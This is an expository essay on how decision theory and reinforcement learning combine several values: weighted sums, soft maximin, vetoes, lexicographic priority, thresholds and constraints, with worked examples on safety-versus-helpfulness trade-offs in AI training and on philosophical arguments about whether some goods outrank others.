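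*Soft maximin* rules are a compromise between adding and maximin. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) proposes several, all of which transform each score x and then add the results. "Exponential loss aversion" uses 1 − e^(−x), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The paper's preferred rule, SFELLA, uses the same formula for scores of zero or less and ln(x + 1) for positive scores. The logarithm has no upper limit, so there is no cap on how much a gain can add to the total.

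The table gives each plan's total under each rule, with the winner in bold. The last two columns show how much plan C's efficiency would have to rise to compensate for a drop in its sustainability from 2 to 1 or from 2 to 0.

| Rule | A (12, 0) | B (10, 1) | C (7, 2) | D (5, 2.5) | E (3, 3) | To offset 2 → 1 | To offset 2 → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | **12** | 11 | 9 | 7.5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
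| Sum of square roots | 3.46 | **4.16** | 4.06 | 3.82 | 3.46 | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| Soft maximin, SFELLA | 2.56 | 3.09 | **3.18** | 3.04 | 2.77 | 4 | 16 |
| Product | 0 | 10 | **14** | 12.5 | 9 | 7 | No rise is enough |
| Soft maximin, exponential | 1.00 | 1.63 | 1.86 | **1.91** | 1.90 | No rise is enough | No rise is enough |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | **3** | No rise is enough | No rise is enough |

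The less compensation a rule allows, the more balanced the plan it selects. But a single choice doesn't identify the rule, because the sum also selects plan B when sustainability has a weight of 2.5. Under the sum, making up for the second lost unit of sustainability takes the same gain on another value as making up for the first, while under every other rule in the table the required gain grows as the sustainability score falls.

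SFELLA never rules out compensation completely, but the gain required soon becomes absurdly large. If the sustainability of plan C fell to −2, its efficiency would have to rise by more than 14,000 units. The minimum has the opposite fault, because a gain on the better score does not change the result. A council that used it would choose (3, 3) over (1,000, 2.9).

All the alternatives also place stricter requirements on the scores than a weighted sum does. Adding the same constant to every plan's sustainability score never changes which plan has the highest sum. But if the council moves the zero point on sustainability up by two units, so that plan C scores (7, 0), SFELLA selects plan D instead. Products are worse, because two negative scores multiply to a positive number. For values such as fuel use, which have no natural zero point between good and bad, the council would have to invent one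 and accept its effect on the choice.

### Testing soft maximin

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested their rules on four small simulated tasks in which an agent gets separate scores for performance and safety. In the first two, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one if it carries two at once. A dropped bottle breaks in one of these tasks, but the agent can pick it up again in the other. In the third task, the agent can save time by leaving doors open. In the fourth, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, it can save time by pushing a box irreversibly into a corner. Each agent learned over 5,000 attempts, and the experimenters repeated every condition 100 times.

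The main alternative was a threshold rule from earlier work by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, which first brings safety up to a set level and then maximises performance. Smith and colleagues also tested a plain sum, and they repeated the tests with one of the two scores multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100. Multiplying safety by 100 turns the plain sum into a weighted sum with a weight of 100 on safety. The figures are average results during learning, and higher is better.

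| Task | Plain sum | Sum with safety × 100 | SFELLA | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.48 | 6.05 | 6.54 | 1.81 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.76 | 27.42 | 27.99 | 27.09 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 3.95 | 4.38 | 3.87 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | 10.86 | −10.29 | 10.76 |

Smith and colleagues emphasise that SFELLA beat the threshold rule on three tasks out of four. But a weighted sum with a weight of 100 on safety came within 0.6 points of SFELLA on those three tasks and did far better on the fourth, Sokoban, where SFELLA failed. This is not very surprising, because the score is itself a weighted sum, in which a unit of safety counts for 10 to 50 units of performance depending on the task. An experiment scored this way can be used to compare how quickly agents learn, but not to find out whether a curve is needed to represent people's values.

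SFELLA had an advantage when nobody had tuned the weights. With performance multiplied by 100, it still scored 6.40 on breakable bottles, against 1.35 for the sum, but with safety multiplied by 100, it fell to −3.49. After learning, the best of the new rules and the threshold rule performed about equally well.

The results above come from agents that applied the curve to their estimates of total future reward. When Smith and colleagues instead applied it to each reward as it arrived, SFELLA lost its lead on breakable bottles. A weighted sum ranks plans the same way in both cases.

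In an essay on the wider research programme, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert list how to scale the objectives suitably as an unsolved problem. They also worry about "decision paralysis", where there are so many objectives, and losses are penalised so steeply, that every action does badly on something and the agent does nothing. They think this could be a useful signal to ask a human. In their 2021 paper, they suggest asking whenever the curved rule excludes an action that a plain sum would have chosen and no other usable plan exists.

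Pihlakas later tested, with Kuriakose, whether language models follow such rules. They gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, a task in which they divided up to ten units per step between two stocks. The reward for each stock was logarithmic, so returns diminished, and the models saw a penalty for letting the stocks drift apart. The models also had to keep one or two quantities near a target. They often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then began maximising a single quantity, even as penalties on the others grew. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each model ten times for 100 steps and identified failures partly by reading the logs, so the study is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does. Both models are also much less capable than current ones.

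*AETDICE* (2026), which presents a training method for non-linear rules, illustrates that such a rule cannot protect a value it leaves out. One of its experiments used a Cobb-Douglas utility, a formula from economics that multiplies powers of quantities, in this case to divide one score by another. A simulated walking robot maximized this ratio so aggressively that it collapsed. Adding a separate safety utility, combined with the first through a concave function (one that flattens as it rises), kept the robot upright.

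### When the size of a difference doesn't count

Decision theorists define the refusal of compensation more strictly. For any two options, Fishburn (1976), in *Noncompensatory Preferences*, lists the values on which the first is better and the values on which the second is better. A preference is *noncompensatory* if these two lists alone determine how the options compare, so that any other pair with the same two lists must be ranked the same way, whatever the sizes of the differences.

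The driver is choosing between a city route that is better for efficiency and another that is better for sustainability. A driver with noncompensatory preferences who takes the city route here must also take it when it saves only one second and burns an extra tank of fuel.

Ranking by the minimum is not noncompensatory in this sense, although no rise in efficiency could rescue plan C in the table. An agent who ranks this way prefers (5, 2.5) to (7, 2), the option that is better on value 2, but prefers (3, 2) to (1, 9), the option that is better on value 1. The lists are the same in both comparisons, so the preference must depend on the sizes. "Noncompensatory" can thus mean that no gain makes up for some losses or that sizes never matter, and a critic of weighted sums may want only the first.

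Few rankings satisfy Fishburn's definition. If two values have at least three levels each and neither value outweighs the other, then two options are equally good whenever each is better on one value. So (2, 3) and (3, 1) are equally good, and so are (3, 1) and (1, 2). If the ranking is complete and transitive, (2, 3) and (1, 2) must also be equally good, but they can't be, because (2, 3) is better on both values. One value must therefore always outweigh the other, which is lexicographic priority. Fishburn proved that the same holds for any number of values.

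An agent who wants to ignore the sizes of gains and losses without giving any value strict priority has to give up completeness or transitivity. Fishburn's definition allows this. Value 1 may outweigh value 2 and value 3 separately but be outweighed by the two together, as in a vote. Fishburn thought noncompensatory preferences were probably much less common than compensatory ones, but that they were sometimes a realistic description or a useful guide.

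Degrees of compensation have proved harder to define. Bouyssou (1986), in *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM*, set out four variants of Fishburn's definition that differ in how they treat values on which the options tie. The ultimate aim was apparently to rank aggregation methods on a scale of "compensatoriness", but a reviewer judged this aim far from attained. The trade-off rates in the table of street plans don't provide such a scale either, because they depend on the starting point and the units.

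### Vetoes

The French school of decision analysis built practical methods on the voting idea. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, traces them to the late 1960s, when analysts ran into difficulties with additive formulas in practice, and to Bernard Roy, who developed the ELECTRE family of methods. The oldest, ELECTRE I, says that option x *outranks* option y if it passes two tests:

- **Concordance.** The values on which x is at least as good as y hold a large enough share of the total weight, for example 60%.
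- **Non-discordance.** On no value is y better than x by more than that value's *veto threshold*.

Suppose helpfulness has 40% of the weight, and honesty and safety have 30% each, with a veto threshold of 5 on safety. Answer X scores 9, 8 and 1 on the three values, and answer Y scores 5, 6 and 7. X scores higher on helpfulness and honesty, which together have 70% of the weight. But Y scores 6 points higher on safety, which exceeds the veto threshold, so X does not outrank Y and would not even if its helpfulness score rose from 9 to 9,000.

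Bouyssou compares the weights here to numbers of votes. Unlike exchange rates, they stay the same when an analyst changes the units of a score. Bouyssou suggests setting a veto threshold by imagining an option that is better than its rival on every value except one, where the option is among the worst and the rival among the best. If the decision-maker still accepts the option, that value needs no veto. Otherwise the analyst narrows the gap on that value until the decision-maker accepts the option, then sets the threshold slightly above that gap.

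The veto stops X from outranking Y, but Y doesn't outrank X either, because only 30% of the weight favors it. An agent that has to give one of the two answers therefore needs a further rule. The veto also takes effect abruptly. A safety loss of 4.9 counts no more than a loss of 0.1, but a loss of 5.1 triggers the veto. Small losses can add up without triggering it. Suppose each new version of a model is more helpful and more honest than the last but 4 units less safe. Every version outranks its predecessor, and after three updates the model has lost 12 units of safety, which the veto would have blocked in a single update.

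Bouyssou accepts that outranking needn't be complete or transitive, and presents the method as a convention that helps people structure their preferences, not as an accurate description of them. That makes sense for a committee, which can discuss a stalemate, but incomplete or intransitive rankings are a bigger drawback for software that has to act thousands of times a day.

### Is safety interchangeable with helpfulness?

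Bao and colleagues use the third commitment to criticize current methods of training AI models. They argue that a weighted sum of rewards treats safety and legality as "fungible with helpfulness", so that a high enough score on one can hide a severe violation of another. They call this an "Archimedean compensatory property", after the principle that enough copies of any positive number, however small, will exceed any other number. They want lexicographic rules or constraints where hard priorities apply, and ordinary training for ordinary requests.

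They are right about the arithmetic. They are less convincing when they extend the criticism from weighted sums to single-number rewards in general. They say that most developers learn the reward from people's comparisons of whole answers. That procedure doesn't require the reward to be linear in safety and helpfulness. A single number can represent any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many answers, including one that puts every unsafe answer at the bottom. Their pilot study found that only 13.7% of 364 responses from four models handled difficult requests in the way they recommend, for example by recognising a conflict or asking for missing information. It doesn't show that adding up rewards was the cause.

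A defender of summing can reply that the scores are wrong. If a violation is so terrible that no ordinary amount of help could justify it, then a safety score that ordinary help can outweigh understates the harm. This is correct, but it makes scoring difficult, because whoever writes the scores must rate rare disasters and everyday lapses accurately on the same scale.

Squaring the safety loss lets a weighted sum rule out serious violations with much less overcaution about minor lapses. Suppose an answer can gain at most 100 units of helpfulness, a serious violation lowers safety by 10 units, and a minor lapse lowers it by 0.5. If the penalty is linear, the weight on safety must be above 10 to ensure that no gain in helpfulness outweighs the serious violation. At that weight, even the minor lapse subtracts about 5 points, so the model withholds any help that involves such a lapse and is worth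 less than that. In one of their rules, Smith and colleagues square the safety loss before weighting it. The serious violation then subtracts 100 times the weight, so any weight above 1 is enough, and at a weight just above 1 the minor lapse subtracts only about 0.25 points.

The result is still a sum, and squaring doesn't change how options rank on safety alone, so it is compatible with how Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ground a value in their companion paper. Training methods for such objectives also exist. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) treats ordinary reinforcement learning as the linear case of a wider problem that also covers penalties for breaking safety limits.

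With a squared penalty, a large enough gain in helpfulness can still offset a violation. To prevent that, the designer can also cap what helpfulness contributes, for instance with the exponential curve, which never exceeds 1. No gain in helpfulness can then offset a safety loss that lowers the total by more than 1, and the ranking remains complete, transitive and continuous.

If the designer caps the gain from each conversation and then adds up the conversations, 60,000 small gains can again outweigh one disaster. Capping the total gain over all conversations prevents this, but then a model that has already helped a great many people has almost no reason to help the next one.

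Even a large penalty allows compensation when the violation is unlikely. A violation with a penalty of 1,000 points and a probability of one in a million takes 0.001 points from the expected total, and a slightly better answer makes up for that. Most people would probably accept such a trade, as they do when they risk a crash by driving to the shops. An agent that gave safety strict priority would refuse it at any probability above zero.

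## Values that take priority over others

Lexicographic priority means using a second value only to break ties on the first. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second letter only when the first letters match. Steep penalties and caps bring a weighted sum closer to this kind of ranking. Whether any single number can reproduce the ranking exactly depends on how many levels the first value can take.

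### Why a single number can fail

If the first score is always a whole number, a simple formula can give the first value priority. It passes the second score through an S-shaped curve that stays strictly between 0 and 1, then adds the result to the first score. An option that scores 7 on the first value then totals between 7 and 8, so it always ranks below an option that scores 8. The formula is additive but not linear, because a sloping straight line eventually leaves the range between 0 and 1.

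Debreu proved in 1954 that no formula can represent this ranking when the first score can be any real number. Suppose a function u did. For each level a of the first value, the option (a, 1) is better than (a, 0), so u(a, 1) is larger than u(a, 0), which leaves a gap between them on the number line. If b is a higher level than a, then (b, 0) beats (a, 1), so the whole gap for b lies above the whole gap for a. Every real number therefore has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, because there is a fraction between any two different numbers, so every real number would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible, because all the fractions can be listed one after another but the real numbers can't, so no such u exists.

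The proof rules out every formula that returns one real number, including curves and products, because it doesn't rely on addition or weights. If the first score can be any fraction, but nothing else, a representing function exists, but it can't be a sum. In a sum, each increase in the first score would have to add more than the second value's entire contribution. Since infinitely many fractions lie between any two, the difference between their totals would have to be infinite.

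Some number systems larger than the real numbers contain *infinitesimals*, which are positive numbers smaller than every positive fraction. In such a system, the first score plus an infinitesimal times the second score ranks options exactly as lexicographic priority does. Strict priority is in this sense a weighted sum in which the second value's weight is infinitely small.

### Lists of utilities

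In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner published the standard replacement for the single number, which is a list of utilities for each outcome. He dropped continuity from the four axioms of expected utility theory and found that the agent still compares gambles by average utility. The agent starts with the average of the first utility on the list and moves to the next one only if the averages are equal.

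*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the theorem with a finite list. A finite list is enough when there are finitely many outcomes, but *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* (Nakamura, 2000) points out that Hausner's axioms can in general produce an infinitely long one. When the outcomes are sequences of events, there are infinitely many of them, so a finite list is an extra assumption.

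An agent's preferences also determine the lists less tightly than they determine ordinary utilities. Adding any multiple of the first utility to the second doesn't change the ranking, because the agent uses the second only to break ties in the first. The preferences therefore don't fix an exchange rate between the two levels. For example, an agent that puts travel time first and fuel second has the same preferences as one that puts travel time first and "fuel plus three times travel time" second.

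Shakerinava and colleagues use an axiom they call Safety First to explain when a list of exactly two utilities is right. It assumes one disastrous outcome so bad that any gamble with a positive chance of it is worse than any gamble without it. This violates continuity, because a mixture of a good safe outcome and the disaster is worse than a mediocre safe outcome at every probability of disaster above zero and better at zero, so no odds make the two equal. If continuity still holds among safe gambles, and the other three axioms hold everywhere, the agent compares the probabilities of safety first, and compares the expected utilities of the safe outcomes only if those probabilities are equal. It prefers a plan that is 99.9% safe and whose safe outcomes have an average utility of 1 to a plan that is 99.8% safe and whose safe outcomes have an average utility of 1,000.

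For decisions made in steps, they add an axiom called Memorylessness. Under this axiom, any event either leaves the ranking of what may follow unchanged or makes everything afterwards irrelevant. An agent can then compute its two utilities step by step. Suppose the rest of a run has a 10% chance of disaster and a second utility of 9, and an event now gives a reward of 5. Without discounting, the second utility becomes 0.9 × 5 + 9 = 13.5, while the chance of disaster stays at 10%. The reward is multiplied by 0.9, the chance of avoiding disaster, because all disasters are equally bad, whatever rewards came before them.

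They then prove that in a finite environment some deterministic policy is best from every starting state, as with a single reward. The proof assumes that the agent discounts later rewards at every level of the list. But the agent doesn't discount safety in the model with one disaster, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the case that motivates the paper.

Safety First also has a practical weakness. In the paper's illustration, reward decides the route from one state because going left is exactly as safe as going right. Estimated accident probabilities almost never tie exactly, so a car that compared them to twelve decimal places would in effect ignore travel time. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict priority suits only objectives that cannot be traded off, which may be less common in practice. They also mention that an ordinary single reward may be enough when the environment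 is known and fixed.

### When a large weight is enough

A weighted sum can reproduce strict priority over any finite set of options. Let g be the smallest difference between two unequal scores on the first value, and R the range of the second value, from its lowest score to its highest. An option that is better on the first value gains at least g there and loses at most R on the second. Its total is therefore higher whenever

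weight 1 ÷ weight 2 > R ÷ g

and if two options tie on the first value, the second decides, as it should.

Suppose a driver choosing among routes A to D puts travel time first and fuel second. The routes' times differ by at least one minute and their fuel use by at most 3 litres, so a weighted sum keeps time first if the weight per minute is more than 3 times the weight per litre. The table uses weights of 4 per minute and 1 per litre, both counted negatively because less time and less fuel are better.

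| Route | Minutes | Litres | Place under strict priority | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 3.5 | 1st | −75.5 |
| B | 18 | 4.0 | 2nd | −76.0 |
| C | 19 | 1.0 | 3rd | −77.0 |
| D | 21 | 1.2 | 4th | −85.2 |
| E (opens later) | 18.5 | 1.0 | between B and C | −75.0 |

The weights rank routes A to D correctly, but when route E opens, they rank it first, although it takes half a minute longer than A. The smallest gap in time, g, is now half a minute, so the ratio of the weights has to exceed 6. If a route were one second slower than A, the ratio would have to exceed 180. A new option can also break the priority by widening the range of fuel use. A route that took 17 minutes and burned 10 litres should come first, but with weights of 4 and 1 it totals −78 and ranks below A. If times can vary continuously, g shrinks to zero and no ratio is large enough, in agreement with Debreu.

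Decimal notation applies the same bound to several values. If three scores are whole numbers from 0 to 9, weights of 100, 10 and 1 turn them into a three-digit number, and comparing such numbers means comparing the hundreds first, then the tens, then the units. With ten values scored in whole numbers from 0 to 100, the same scheme makes the first weight about 10¹⁸ times the last. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it would lose the last value.

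### Ethical embedding

An agent trained by reinforcement learning only needs to find the best policy, so the weight can often be much smaller than this bound. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) presents *ethical embedding*, a method for computing the weight.

In their example, an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. Its individual reward is 20 at its destination and −1 at every other step. Its ethical reward is 1 for using the bin and −1 for hitting the other agent. A policy counts as ethical if it breaks no moral norm and earns the most praise possible. The designer wants the agent to learn the ethical policy with the highest individual return, which gives ethics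 lexicographic priority over individual reward.

The method has three steps:

1. Find all the policies that are best under some positive weights. This set is the *convex hull*. Here it has three members. With the individual return first and the ethical return second, they score (4.67, −0.5) for an "unethical" policy, (1.43, 0.12) for a "regimented" one that never hits anybody, and (0.59, 0.24) for the ethical one, which always uses the bin.
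2. Take the two policies with the highest ethical returns.
3. Fix the individual weight at 1, and calculate the ethical weight at which these two tie: (1.43 − 0.59) ÷ (0.24 − 0.12) = 7.

Any ethical weight above 7 makes the ethical policy the only optimal one. The calculation can leave out the unethical policy because each move towards ethics along the convex hull requires a higher weight than the one before. Moving from the unethical policy to the regimented one requires a weight of about 5.2, so a weight high enough for the last move is also high enough for the earlier one. The general bound, R ÷ g, would have given 4.08 ÷ 0.12 = 34.

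Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists in every finite environment where ethical behaviour is possible at all. Any rival with a higher individual return has a lower ethical return, so it loses once the ethical weight is large enough. Only finitely many rivals matter, and the largest of their weights takes care of them all. The guarantee covers the best policy, so the agent still has to find it. In the garbage game, a simple learning method did so with a weight of 7.1. (One passage prints the weight as 0.71, but at that weight the unethical policy would have been best.)

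*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several values in a strict order of priority. A workshop version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023), proves that positive weights exist for any such order in a finite environment. The proof combines the lower values into one reward, then finds a weight large enough for the top value to outweigh that combination.

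The workshop version tests the method on a simulated car that has to reach a destination. Safety comes first, then comfort, then achievement, which stands for reaching the destination quickly. Hitting a pedestrian lowers safety by 10 units, and driving over a bumpy area lowers comfort by 10 units. A policy that maximized only achievement would score 10 on achievement, −20 on comfort and −7.5 on safety. The car learned the policy that follows the priority order, which scores 6 on achievement and 0 on both comfort and safety.

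The weights that produced this result were 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, so safety had the lowest weight despite having the highest priority. This was harmless on this map because one policy avoids every pedestrian and every bump. On a map that forced a choice between hitting one bump and hitting one pedestrian, the same weights would subtract 7.5 points for the bump and 5.5 for the pedestrian, so the car would hit the pedestrian.

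The calculation gave no reason to prefer these weights to safer ones. It minimizes the ethical policy's total reward, on the assumption that providing incentives uses the designer's resources. But the ethical policy scores zero on both comfort and safety, so its total is 6 whatever their weights are, even if the designer multiplies the safety weight by a hundred.

A designer can recompute the weights whenever the environment changes, but this soon becomes slow. In a synthetic test with seven values and about 820,000 states, the method took almost five hours, and finding the convex hull took nearly all of that time. Almost every test with more than seven values took over ten hours.

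### Choosing the best policy and ranking all of them

These guarantees are consistent with a result by Skalse and Abate, who proved that no single reward can express lexicographic priority, apart from degenerate cases such as two rewards that rank all policies the same way. Their theorem is about ranking every policy, including bad and random ones, while ethical embedding only has to put the right policy at the top.

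Random policies make it impossible for a weighted sum to reproduce the full ranking. Suppose a clumsy agent in the garbage game always uses the bin but then dawdles, so its individual return is −1 and its ethical return is 0.24. A second agent follows the ethical policy but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of following the regimented one, so its returns are about 0.59 and 0.23988. Strict priority for ethics ranks the clumsy agent higher, because it is ahead by 0.00012 on ethics, even though it is behind by about 1.59 on individual return. A weighted sum would need an ethical weight above 13,000 to give the same ranking. If the second agent's chance of following the regimented policy were one in a million, the weight would have to exceed 13 million. Random policies can bring the gap g arbitrarily close to zero, so no fixed weight works for all of them.

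To find the best policy, though, the designer can ignore random policies. A random policy's returns are an average of the returns of deterministic policies, so under a weighted sum it can't beat the best of them. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so g and R are fixed and a large enough weight exists. Skalse and Abate observe that any given deterministic policy is optimal under some reward, which they consider a rather trivial sense of expressing a task.

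They prefer the stricter test because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre policies they do find. The garbage game supports their view. With an ethical weight of 7.1, the ethical policy totals 2.294 and the regimented one 2.282. A small error in learning could reverse this difference of 0.012. The smallest sufficient weight leaves the smallest margin, so a designer who expects imperfect learning should choose a much larger weight.

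### Thresholds

Someone who says that punctuality comes first rarely means that saving one second justifies using a tank of fuel. *Thresholded lexicographic ordering* allows for this. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) give each value except the last a threshold and treat any score above the threshold as equal to it. The agent then compares the capped scores in order of priority. If the threshold is a 30-minute journey, trips of 25 and 29 minutes tie on time, and fuel decides between them. Strict priority still applies to trips longer than 30 minutes, so a 31-minute trip is preferred to a 32-minute one however much more fuel it uses.

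Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, instead use *slack*, the amount by which the agent may fall short of the best achievable score. A driver might accept any route up to 20% slower than the fastest, then choose the one that uses the least fuel. This avoids setting a threshold that may be impossible to meet, but it makes the choice depend on what else is available. Suppose one route takes 25 minutes and 3 litres, and another takes 29 minutes and 1 litre. The limit is 30 minutes, so the driver takes the second. Then a third route opens that takes 22 minutes and 4 litres. The limit falls to 26.4 minutes, and the driver switches to the first route. A route the driver doesn't take has reversed the choice between the other two. No fixed ranking of routes can produce this pattern, so no weighted sum can either.

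Thresholds also cause trouble for learning. Common methods estimate how good each action is from the current state onwards, regardless of how the agent got there. Suppose a driver wants to arrive within 30 minutes and, if that is possible, to save fuel. At a junction, one road takes 10 minutes and 3 litres, and the other takes 15 minutes and 1 litre. A driver who has already travelled for 12 minutes should take the road that uses less fuel, but after 18 minutes that road would make the driver late. Unless the state includes the time already spent, the learner can't distinguish the two situations. Tercan and Prabhu found that a well-known method with thresholds fails on an important class of problems, in which reaching a goal takes priority over requirements about the path. They propose adjusting the policy directly to improve the most important unmet objective without worsening those ranked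 above it.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. A student model learns from several specialists, each of which corrects a particular kind of failing. The method scores each of the student's answers on every objective, finds the most important objective on which the answer falls short, and has the matching specialist correct the answer. If the correction conflicts with the specialist for a more important objective, the method modifies the correction. Nobody has to specify how much of one objective is worth how much of another.

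### Constraints and their hidden weights

Engineers more often express priority as a constraint, optimising one objective while keeping another within a limit. In the extreme case, strict priority, the second objective is optimised only among the solutions that are best for the first. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), a paper on training models with data from several kinds of sensor, formulates a two-level priority this way. A looser limit on the first objective leaves more room to improve the second.

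Thresholds and constraints are closely related too. Tercan and Prabhu note that if an agent can meet all its thresholds at once, their order makes no difference and the problem is an ordinary constrained one. Otherwise the agent can add the thresholds one at a time, most important first, until it reaches one it can't meet together with the earlier ones.

A constraint has an implicit weight, its *Lagrange multiplier*, which is the rate at which the best achievable result would improve if the limit were slightly looser. Suppose a firm's delivery robots can follow any of three policies, or mix them at random, and the firm wants as many deliveries as possible while averaging at most two incidents a year.

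| Policy | Incidents | Deliveries a day | Total with a weight of 6 | Deliveries after roadworks | Total after roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Normal | 1 | 90 | 84 | 80 | 74 |
| Fast | 3 | 100 | 82 | 100 | 82 |

Before the roadworks, the best solution is to follow the normal and fast policies half the time each, which gives 95 deliveries and 2 incidents. Moving from normal to fast adds 10 deliveries and 2 incidents, so the multiplier is 5 deliveries per incident. If the firm subtracts 5 from the total for each incident, the two policies tie at 85. The half-and-half mixture is then one of the best solutions but not the only one, because every mixture of the two policies also scores 85. A constraint can therefore require randomness, but a weighted sum never does.

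A cautious firm might give up a few deliveries and set the weight at 6, so the robots always choose the normal policy and stay well within the limit. Then roadworks slow the normal policy. The multiplier rises from 5 to 10, but the weight stays at 6, so the robots switch to the fast policy and cause three incidents a year. A firm that had kept the constraint would have kept mixing the two policies and stayed at two incidents. The weight needed to enforce a limit depends on what the agent could achieve by breaking the limit, so it changes with the environment even when nobody's values do.

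A constraint gives no weight to further safety once the limit is met. A firm that allows two incidents would accept the second to make one more delivery. Shakerinava and colleagues add that constraints, unlike strict priority, violate independence as well as continuity, so the best policy may have to be random and may depend on where the agent starts.

### Can some goods outrank any amount of others?

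All of these methods assume that someone has already decided which values come first. Philosophers have debated whether any good outranks another no matter how much of the other there is. John Stuart Mill thought that people who know both higher and lower pleasures would not give up the higher for any quantity of the lower. In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin distinguished two versions of this idea. In the stronger version, *trumping*, any amount of one good, however small, is better than any amount of another. In the weaker version, *discontinuity*, enough of the first good is better than any amount of the second. Griffin found the weaker version more plausible. For example, fifty years of life at a very high level, with close relationships and accomplishments, might be better than any number of years barely worth living, even if a single minute at the high level isn't.

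Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz call these relations strong and weak superiority. A weighted sum with positive weights allows neither. But capping the lesser good's contribution, as with the cap on helpfulness, allows weak superiority, because enough of the greater good can contribute more than the cap. This requires neither lexicographic priority nor a break with continuity.

The main objection to superiority between goods uses a sequence that runs from a great good through many others to a trivial one, each only slightly less valuable in kind than the one before. It seems that a large enough quantity could always make up for such a slight drop in quality. If so, some amount of the second good is at least as good as any given amount of the first, some amount of the third is at least as good as that, and so on. By transitivity, some amount of the trivial good is at least as good as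 the starting amount of the great good. Anyone who believes that the great good is superior to the trivial one must therefore accept that, at some step in the sequence, no quantity can make up for a slight loss of quality.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Millian Superiorities* (2005), showed that this break must exist but can be mild. Even if the first good in the sequence is strongly superior to the last, no good has to be strongly superior to the next. It is enough for one to be weakly superior. For example, suppose there are 52 goods that come in whole units, and the total value of each good has a cap. The first unit of a good contributes half of its cap, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The caps fall in steps of 0.1, from 10 for the first good to 4.9 for the last. One unit of the first good contributes 5, which is more than any amount of the last can contribute, so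 the first is strongly superior to the last. But two units of the second good contribute 7.425 and beat one unit of the first. It takes seven units of the first good to beat any amount of the second, so the first is only weakly superior to the second. The same is true of every other pair of neighbours.

Other replies challenge the argument's logic. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that "better than" isn't transitive, so each step in a sequence can be an improvement even though the end isn't better than the start. This is a large concession, because it also rules out any representation by numbers, including Hausner's lists. Denying completeness is a smaller one. If some neighbouring goods are incomparable in certain amounts, no quantity of the one is at least as good as the other, and the chain stops without a sharp boundary between superior and inferior goods.

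The capped model is more convincing within one life than across many. A person's thousandth pleasant afternoon plausibly adds less to their life than the first. But a cap on the total harm from headaches would imply that a headache matters less because many strangers have headaches too, which is harder to accept.

Risk adds a further difficulty. A capped sum can allow someone to risk a fatal crash by driving to a pharmacy for a headache cure, and still rank one death as worse than any number of headaches. But if a billion people each accept a one-in-a-million risk of death, about a thousand of them will die, and together they will have traded a thousand lives for a billion cured headaches. Alastair Norcross used such cases in *Comparing Harms* (1997) to argue that enough headaches do outweigh a death. A believer in superiority can reply that each driver takes the risk for their own benefit,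 which is different from imposing a death on one person to relieve others. This defends the drivers, but it relies on consent and on who bears the risk, and a ranking based only on amounts of two goods includes neither.

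## Three things indifference can mean

A value the agent doesn't care about is the opposite extreme from a value with strict priority. But a driver who says "I don't mind which route we take" could mean any of three things. The driver may not care about fuel, may care about both fuel and time and find the two routes equally good, or may be unable to rank the routes. In a weighted sum, a value the agent doesn't care about has a weight of zero, and two options the agent finds equally good have equal totals. No single weighted sum can represent being unable to rank two options, though a range of weights can.

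### A weight of zero

An agent is indifferent to a value if changing an option's score on that value, and nothing else, never changes how the option ranks. In a weighted sum, this happens exactly when that value's weight is zero. If an agent finds options scoring (5, 3) and (5, 1) equally good, the second value's weight must be zero, because the totals differ by twice that weight. This one tie means the agent ignores the second value everywhere. So a weighted sum can't represent a passenger who stops caring about legroom once there is enough of it, or the adviser for whom tact matters except in an emergency.

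The two 2026 papers on learning value systems differ on whether a weight can be zero. In the paper on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues allow it, and nine of the ten simulated drivers in one of their experiments ignore at least one value. In the companion paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define every weight as strictly between 0 and 1 and compute the weights with *softmax*, a formula that raises e to the power of each number in a list and divides each result by their total. Powers of e are always positive, so no weight can reach zero. Inputs of 5 and −5, for example, give weights of about 0.99995 and 0.00005. Training also slows down as a weight approaches zero, because the same small change in the input moves a weight of 0.001 about 250 times less than a weight of 0.5.

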